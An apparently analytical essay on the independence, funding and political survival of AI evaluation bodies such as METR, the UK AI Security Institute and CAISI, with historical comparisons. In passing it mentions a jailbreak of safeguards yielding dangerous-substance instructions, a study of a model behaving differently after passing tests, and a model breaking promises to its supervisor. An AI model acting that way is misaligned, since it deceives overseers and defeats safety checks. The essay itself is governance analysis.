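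Staff move between evaluators, AI companies, policy centres and funders. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) maps the connections of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations. The head of one member, Guidelight, previously worked for OpenAI, a Georgetown University policy centre and a philanthropy linked to effective altruism. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) points out that METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares an office building with some of them.

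Under METR's own policy, the test for a conflict of interest is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail of it would have "materially less trust" in an assessment. Bak-Coleman thinks an outsider would in this case, and compares the arrangement to oil company owners funding the companies' inspectors. This is a fair question about how the public will see evaluators. But a map of connections can't show that anyone changed a result, and the report by METR and Redwood was unflattering to OpenAI.

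### Accusations and replies

The first prominent accusation came in October 2023, when Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI policy fellows in Washington. Lazzaro (2023), summarizing the findings for Fortune, wrote that more than a dozen fellows worked in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The Horizon Institute, which places them, had received its first $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The AI researcher Deborah Raji argued that the foundation's preferred policy, a licence for advanced AI, would protect the largest companies from competition. A spokesman replied that Horizon was a separate organization and denied that the foundation had a say in choosing, training or placing fellows, according to *Big money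 AI tech network has tentacles throughout Washington* in the conservative magazine The New American.

In September 2026, after several AI company leaders called for slower development, the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on social media. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, described organizations linked to effective altruism as a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wanted regulation harmful to American competitiveness. For *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a memo circulating in the White House in which an outside adviser wrote that the movement had "built the AI-doom pipeline".

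Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, describes these attacks as a way to discredit worries about AI before those worries lead to legislation. If that is their purpose, they had not worked by late September, as 63% of Americans in a recent Politico poll thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, replied that people sometimes misunderstand the movement because its ideas are "just strange enough". He told the news agency AFP that global health had long received much more of the movement's money than AI, according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). Others stressed that the movement has no leader. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, the Open Philanthropy grantmaker lukeprog had earlier credited most concrete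 progress on the worst AI risks to dozens of people who worked for years "mostly behind-the-scenes". lukeprog was addressing supporters who wanted louder campaigns, but the remark also helps explain why critics suspect hidden influence.

The critics contradict one another, since Raji thinks the network's policies would help big AI companies and Sacks thinks they would hold American AI back. Scientific societies have also placed fellows in Congress since the 1970s, which weakens the charge of covert influence. But these points address only the claim that someone directs the network. If most applicants already agree with a foundation, it can influence what Congress hears without selecting the fellows.

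### Experiments on advocacy and credibility

The evidence on whether advocacy makes scientists less credible is mixed. E Magazine's *Why Scientists Should Speak Out* describes an experiment that John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University published in 2017. More than 1,200 Americans each read one of six Facebook posts by an invented climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and rated his credibility. In the mildest post, Wilson only reported that carbon dioxide levels were rising. In others, he urged action on climate change in general, limits on emissions from coal power stations, or more nuclear power.

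Wilson's credibility fell only when he recommended nuclear power, according to PsyPost. Limits on coal are just as specific a policy, and recommending them did him no harm, so a public objection to scientists endorsing specific policies cannot fully explain the drop. Readers may have minded the nuclear proposal because it was more controversial, or because they did not expect it from a climate scientist. *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) reports that Simon Donner, a climate scientist who welcomed the results, warned colleagues not to treat them as "a green light" to say anything.

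Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024), in *Politicized Scientists*, found a clearer penalty, but tested signs of party loyalty rather than policy advice. They showed 1,700 Americans profiles of invented academics whose posts, based on real ones, were neutral or leaned towards one party. The table compares the partisan academics with the neutral ones.

| Academic's posts | Loss of credibility | Loss of readers' willingness to read the academic's opinions |
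|---|---|---|
| Strongly Republican | 39% | 42% |
| Moderately Republican | 9% | 8% |
| Moderately Democratic | 7% | 4.5% |
| Strongly Democratic | 11% | 10.7% |

The main results held in a second sample of 2,000 people. Much of the penalty came from readers who supported the other party. Democrats, for example, trusted neutral and Democratic academics about equally.

The two experiments are compatible. They suggest that scientists lose little credibility by recommending a policy in their own field, unless the policy is divisive, but lose more by seeming to belong to a political party. Neither experiment tested ministers or civil servants, who may judge advisers by their past work, and neither examined the effects of a scientist campaigning for years.

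Alabrese and colleagues also found that when economists shared research on a politically sensitive subject, Republicans considered them less credible if the findings did not suit their side, even when the economists gave no sign of their own politics. An intermediary that avoids recommendations may therefore still lose credibility if its subject has become partisan. According to a 2024 survey that Forlini cites, about 70% of effective altruists lean left, which makes it easier for opponents to present their research as the product of one party.

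### The case for speaking out

Some researchers think neutrality can mislead. A panel that lists "do nothing" among four policies, all in the same calm tone, may lead a minister to think that doing nothing is reasonable, even if most of its members privately consider it reckless. Silence also leaves the argument to companies, which have no obligation to be neutral. The Breakthrough Institute's *What Role for Experts in the Climate Debate?* asks whether scientists who believe that delay endangers society have a duty to promote the policies they think follow from their findings.

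The argument for experts recommending a policy is strongest in a case like Pielke's tornado, where people share a goal and the experts know what threatens it. Nobody wants an AI system that deceives its operators, so an expert who knew that one was about to do so should tell people to switch it off. But alignment researchers do not know this about most systems. They disagree about how likely the danger is, and governments disagree about how much economic growth or military advantage to give up to reduce it. Expertise helps more with estimating the danger than with deciding what to give up.

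Experts can answer much of the objection without recommending anything. They can say how likely they think a disaster is, how bad it would be and which options would not prevent it. "We think waiting a year carries a 10% chance of serious harm" is a claim about the world, however alarming it sounds. A minister who has been given this warning can still decide to wait, but cannot later deny having received it.

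Those who want to advocate a policy can do so openly as individuals. Yoshua Bengio signed a public letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Eight months later, the UK government chose him to chair the *International AI Safety Report*, which recommends no policies. His views were already public, which is better than stealth advocacy, but anyone who dislikes the report can cite the letter against it.

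### Disclosure, mixed funding and separate bodies

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, and the AI Evaluator Forum has already written a standard for evaluators' independence. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds that the standard's employment rules omit recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The forum could correct these omissions by asking more questions, but disclosure doesn't remove an evaluator's wish to be invited back. Declarations of interests also rarely cover beliefs, though an evaluator who owns no shares may still be influenced by having spent ten years among people who expect a catastrophe.

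Mixed funding gives an organization less reason to please any one donor. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, but said when announcing this that pooled or government money would be better. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) has since stated that evaluators should not own equity in the companies they examine. Pooled money would make evaluators less dependent on a company, but it would not solve the problem of shared belief if every contributor had the same outlook. The Health Effects Institute was convincing because its two sponsors wanted different answers. An alignment evaluator could come closer to this with money from a national science agency or insurers, and with reviewers who doubt that the danger is large.

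A third remedy is to separate assessment from campaigning. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, has a sister organization, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. The two are legally separate, but few legislators would notice because their names are almost the same. Separation would be more convincing with different leaders, staff and donors. But the people who understand a finding best would then take no part in the public argument about it.

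A complete ban on advocacy by evaluators would also go too far. METR has good reason to ask for better access to models, since it knows what it was unable to examine. Campaigning for or against the release of a model it was testing would be riskier, because readers could suspect METR of choosing its tests to suit the campaign. But requests for access also serve evaluators' own interests. The AI Evaluator Forum published a letter urging AI companies to rely on independent evaluators, and its members would get much of that work.

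## Surviving a change of government

An intermediary that recommends nothing can still lose its budget or its members when the government changes. Guston expected an organization to be stable if it depends on two sides, because its staff must avoid alienating either. The US Office of Technology Assessment is a good test of this idea because Democrats and Republicans governed it together. It earned respect in both parties, but Congress still closed it in 1995.

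### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the office in 1972 to avoid relying on the executive branch for technical advice. Six senators and six representatives sat on its board, half from each party regardless of who controlled Congress. By the 1990s it had about 200 staff and cost about $22 million a year. It published some 750 reports over its lifetime.

A congressional committee usually requested a study, and the board decided whether to approve it. The staff then assembled an advisory panel of experts and interested parties, such as companies, unions and environmental groups, but wrote the report themselves. Before publication the board voted on whether to release the report, but voting to release it did not mean endorsing it. The reports described several options and their likely consequences without recommending one, much as Pielke's honest broker would.

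The Office of Technology Assessment had to earn its reputation for neutrality. In the 1970s some Republicans suspected it of working for Senator Edward Kennedy, an early chair of its board. John Gibbons, who directed it from 1979 to 1993, won over many of them. The political scientist Bruce Bimber argued in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996) that neutrality was a strategy for survival, because the office served committees with members from both parties. This supports Guston's account of how answering to two principals affects an organization's staff.

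The office was neutral but still published unwelcome findings. In 1984 it released a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter on President Reagan's plan for a shield against Soviet missiles. Carter concluded that a perfect defence was too unlikely to base policy on. The Defense Department wanted the paper withdrawn, but the office had outside experts review it and stood by it.

In the November 1994 elections Republicans won both chambers of Congress for the first time in 40 years, having promised to shrink government. The House voted to keep a smaller version of the office, on a proposal by Amo Houghton, a Republican on its board. But the final budget paid only for shutting it down. Four explanations are common:

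| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans wanted a symbolic saving | They had promised to cut Congress's own costs, and could abolish a whole agency | The saving was tiny, and they kept larger agencies |
| Conservatives resented its findings | The missile defence paper had angered the Reagan administration | That dispute was ten years old, and senior Republicans defended the office |
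| Its reports came too late | Many took 18 months or more | Congress had accepted this pace for two decades |
| Few members depended on it | Committee chairs requested most of the studies, and Democrats had just lost those positions | Members of both parties voted to save it |

The first explanation accounts for when the office was cut but not why it was chosen. The Congressional Research Service, which answers questions from any member, often within days, survived the same cuts. The comparison is not conclusive, because the Service was also older and larger, but it suggests that the office was vulnerable because it was useful to too few people. Bimber's account supports this, since the office's strategy of offending nobody had left it with few allies who would fight for it.

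The balanced board could not save the office because it did not control the budget. Suppose each of two parties has a 10% chance of turning against an organization, independently of the other. If both must agree to close it, the chance of closure is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If either can close it alone, the chance is 1 − (0.9 × 0.9), or 19%, almost twice the 10% risk with a single sponsor. The board made the office look like the first case, but both chambers had to approve its funding every year, so either could end it. A second sponsor may improve how an organization behaves and still make it easier to close.

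Congress stopped funding the office but never repealed the 1972 law that created it. Attempts to revive the office have failed. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, expanded its own technology assessments instead.

### The vaccine committee

A government can also keep an advisory body and replace its members. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices has advised the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) since 1964 on who should receive which vaccines. Once the CDC adopts a recommendation, most private insurers must cover the vaccine.

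On 9 June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 voting members of the committee. Senator Bill Cassidy had said in February, when explaining his vote to confirm Kennedy, that Kennedy would keep the committee unchanged. Kennedy said that conflicts of interest had made the committee a "rubber stamp" for vaccines, and that only replacing every member would restore public confidence. The Biden administration had appointed all 17, and Kennedy noted that, because their terms were staggered, the Trump administration could not otherwise have appointed a majority until 2028.

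Two days later Kennedy named eight replacements, one of whom withdrew before the first meeting. Medical associations objected that several of the eight lacked relevant expertise or had spread doubts about vaccines. The evidence for the official reason is also weak. A study published in JAMA that August found that the share of members reporting a conflict of interest had fallen from 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024. Kennedy had a fairer point when he objected that one president had chosen every member, but he then chose the new committee himself.

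The new committee soon changed its advice. In June it voted against flu vaccines containing the preservative thimerosal. In September it stopped recommending COVID-19 vaccines to everyone and left the decision to individuals. In December it voted to end the recommendation that all newborns receive a hepatitis B vaccine.

Many people who used to follow the committee turned to other sources. The American Academy of Pediatrics published its own vaccine schedule, and California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed an alliance to issue joint recommendations. The insurers' trade association promised that its members would keep covering the vaccines on the earlier list until the end of 2026. The committee kept its name and legal role but lost credibility with these groups, though some people who distrusted the old committee may have found the new one more credible.

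Congress could close the technology office without much immediate effect because no law depended on its reports. The vaccine committee's advice, by contrast, triggered legal duties, so a government that wanted different rules had a reason to keep the committee and change its members. An AI panel whose verdict automatically blocked a model's release would risk having its members replaced for the same reason.

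### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK institute answers only to ministers, yet it has done better than the technology office when power changed hands. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up a taskforce in 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. Labour kept the institute after winning the 2024 election, and it has also survived a later change of prime minister.

In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on serious risks, such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, rather than on bias or freedom of speech. In *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, a paper for the Technology Policy Institute, Wallsten (2026) takes the new name as a sign of narrower scope and decline. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, Rob Reich (2025), a Stanford political philosopher who had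 worked at the institute's American counterpart, saw little more than a change of branding.

Reich's reading has held up better for alignment research. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for outside researchers, with Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon and Anthropic among its partners. The word "security" may have protected this work by linking it to something every government wants. The institute dropped research on social bias, which lacked that protection.

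The institute began with £100 million and by 2025 had more than 100 technical staff. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presents the wider package as a way to help British AI companies grow and to keep the country safe. These aims can conflict, and the same ministers would decide between them.

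Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, call the institute highly effective. They credit it with recruiting leading technical staff for less than companies pay, and with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. Finding a vulnerability helps the public only if the company then fixes it. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, the institute's free testing software.

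In a question in the House of Lords, a member said the institute had found ways around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models, including how to extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released Fable 5 anyway. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models before launch, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. Releasing a model after such a warning isn't necessarily reckless, since the company may have fixed the problem first, but the institute had no power to require a fix.

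There is good evidence that ministers use the institute's work. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament in September 2026 that the length of cyber tasks leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well above this trend. Narayan attributed the doubling figure to the institute's tests (*Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan, 2026). The institute also wrote directly to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November 2026, and Downing Street published the letter the next day.

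It is harder to show that the institute has changed policy. Its findings may have helped persuade ministers to increase its budget, but the incidents of that summer, including the attack on Hugging Face, could explain the increase on their own. The government had still not given the institute any legal power over AI companies. When the chair of a Commons committee wrote about AI regulation, Narayan (2026) replied on 23 September, saying only that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

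### Seventeen days without early access

The institute has depended on companies' goodwill from the start. In 2024 a committee of MPs found that some developers had not let the institute test their models before release, as Rowe reported in *MPs on AI*. In 2026 a minister told Parliament that the institute had "engaged with" all the leading companies before they released models, though this may mean less than a full test.

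The next obstacle came in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until American agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials wanted to secure American systems first. One explained the policy by saying, "Because they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model, the second model in a month that it had not submitted, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026).

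The White House reversed the request in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days without access. That is the time between the first news report of the request and the news of its reversal, so the actual interruption may have been longer.

No British minister had turned against the institute, and the companies had previously cooperated. The institute still lost early access because a foreign government with no formal role in running it could influence the companies. An analysis of only the institute's principals would miss this weakness.

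Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute rely less on testing unreleased models. It could help set requirements for British testing companies, which the national accreditation service would certify. It could also do more research with ARIA, a public research agency, on verifying AI systems. The institute could continue this work if it lost access to models again, but ministers would not learn from it what the newest model can do. Working with ARIA could also create a conflict of interest. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, objected to ARIA's chair keeping that post while taking a lobbying role at Anthropic.

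### From the US AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The US AI Safety Institute had weaker legal and financial backing. Vice President Kamala Harris announced it at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, and the Commerce Department housed it within its standards agency. Congress never authorized it or gave it its own budget. Wallsten puts its funding at $10 million. Reich says the department had to pay for it with "couch change", so the staff was always small. Stanford paid Reich's salary, which Reich considered one of the main qualifications for the job.

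The institute worked on better methods of testing AI, ran tests on unreleased models, and helped other countries do the same. Companies had voluntarily agreed to give it access. Reich thinks this was an easy deal for them to accept, because a company could then say it was not the only judge of its own models, and could point to the government's tests if something went wrong. The staff worried that people would mistake a narrow set of security tests for a certificate of safety.

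In June 2025, five months after President Trump returned to office, the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said governments had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The department told the centre to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, to examine foreign AI systems, and to oppose foreign rules that burdened American companies.

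The centre kept making voluntary agreements with developers and testing for several of the same dangers, so Wallsten overstates the change by describing it as a complete shift of mission from safety to deregulation. The centre has since evaluated Chinese models such as DeepSeek's, and in 2026 it began an initiative on standards for AI agents. But defending an industry against foreign regulation is a new task, and other governments may reasonably wonder whether it affects how the centre treats American models.

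Reich predicted in March 2025 that the new administration would still want expertise on biological weapons and cyberattacks, and this proved largely right. In 2026 Trump signed an order for classified tests of AI's cyber capabilities and a voluntary system for giving the government early access to models, according to a hearing transcript published by Tech Policy Press. The order gave these tasks to the Treasury and the departments of Homeland Security and War, so more powerful agencies now work in the centre's field. The Straits Times reported that in October a presidential task force told developers to report security incidents.

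In Washington, only the work that mattered for national security survived. The reward-seeking study would partly fit that remit, since an official could present it as a warning that a model might pass a security test and behave differently afterwards. The finding that a model breaks promises to its supervisor has no obvious place in a programme about weapons and hacking.

### The Commons report on voluntary access

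The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee examined the British arrangement that autumn. It first heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety, then from four AI companies, the institute and officials, according to its announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Its report followed five weeks later. Seven of the committee's eleven members belonged to the governing party, which makes its criticism of the government's approach harder to dismiss as partisan.

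The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises the institute's work but stresses that the institute is not a regulator. The committee warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee three things:

- access to new models before release
- disclosure of incidents
- action when the institute and a company reach different conclusions about safety

It lists ten gaps in British law and policy. The second is the lack of legal powers to access models, and the third is the lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims. Others include the lack of compulsory incident reporting and of any power to halt a release.

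Verification depends on access, but access alone would not be enough. In the Lords example, the institute had tested the models, and the dispute was over what should happen next. The committee wants a government that answers to Parliament to decide how much risk is acceptable. The institute could then report a weakness without having to decide whether to block the product.

A British law would still have limits. The committee acknowledges that companies based in the United States and China, outside the UK's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. Parliament could make early testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company could then release it there later, or not at all. If the US government forbade early sharing, the company could not obey both governments and launch on time.

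### What different protections cost

Each of the usual protections guards against a particular threat, but most also make an intermediary less responsive to officials or reduce its access to companies.

| Protection | Main threat it addresses | How it can fail | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | A minister abolishes the body | Legislators stop funding it, as with the technology office | Its remit may go out of date |
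| Fixed terms | A minister replaces the experts | The minister can dismiss them early, as with the vaccine committee | New ministers may ignore their predecessors' appointees |
| Several funders | One funder withdraws | The host institution can still close it | Funders must agree on what to study |
| Endowment outside government | A legislature cuts the annual budget | The founders' preferences last as long as the money | Officials have little influence over its questions and no duty to share secrets with it |
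| International membership | One government takes control | Governments leave or stop cooperating | Decisions take longer and confidential access is harder |

A statute would help the UK institute most if it included a right of access, which the technology office never needed. The statute should define the institute's task broadly, because a law that listed today's tests would soon be obsolete. But requiring companies to give access may make them less open, since staff who now discuss a problem informally might send every question to their lawyers.

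Fixed terms protect experts only if the law limits the reasons for dismissing them. Even then, a new government could stop asking for their advice. Shorter terms would keep technical knowledge current but let each government appoint more of the experts. No term length handles both concerns well in AI, where a specialist's knowledge can quickly become outdated.

Having several funders reduces dependence on any one of them, but it does not guarantee survival. Oxford closed its Future of Humanity Institute, an influential centre for research on AI and other large risks, in 2024, even though the institute had millions of pounds from philanthropic sources. Equal funding at the Health Effects Institute also let the less willing sponsor limit the budget. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to accredit evaluators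 and distribute money to them. That body would also need protection from its funders.

Wallsten makes the most detailed case for an endowment. The paper proposes an institution of about 14 resident scholars, located away from political capitals, with a budget of $12 million a year. An irrevocable endowment of about $300 million would fund this at a spending rate of 4% a year. Wallsten's model is the RAND Corporation, where researchers developed much of the vocabulary of nuclear strategy, such as "second-strike capability", over about 15 years. The paper acknowledges that RAND escaped democratic oversight, made serious mistakes over Vietnam, and later suffered from its dependence on federal money.

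Wallsten argues that the scholars would not need access to private models or training data because they would study governments, companies and incentives. This would make the institution hard to threaten, but it could not repeat the reward-seeking experiment or test a new model. Wallsten cites Guston's view that such bodies should answer to both science and politics, yet an irrevocable endowment would free the scholars from having to satisfy either. Wallsten also recommends publication requirements and outside challenge, but these are weaker forms of accountability. The design is better suited to questions that can be studied slowly, such as whether companies' safety policies constrain them, than to urgent ones, such as a minister's question about next month's release.

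International membership spreads the political risk across several governments. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members, including the UK, Japan, Kenya and the EU. Wallsten objects that the network is only as durable as its most fragile member. That is true of access to American models, but if one member leaves, the others can keep sharing methods and staff training. Inspect, for instance, would remain available to all of them.

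The network also has to choose its members. Reich describes one design that would unite democracies and another that would include any government willing to share the science of testing, including China's. The second would cover more of the world's developers and make it harder to dismiss the network as one bloc's project. But companies would be less willing to show that network their unreleased models, and the US government, which hesitated in September to let even Britain see one early, would probably forbid them to do so.
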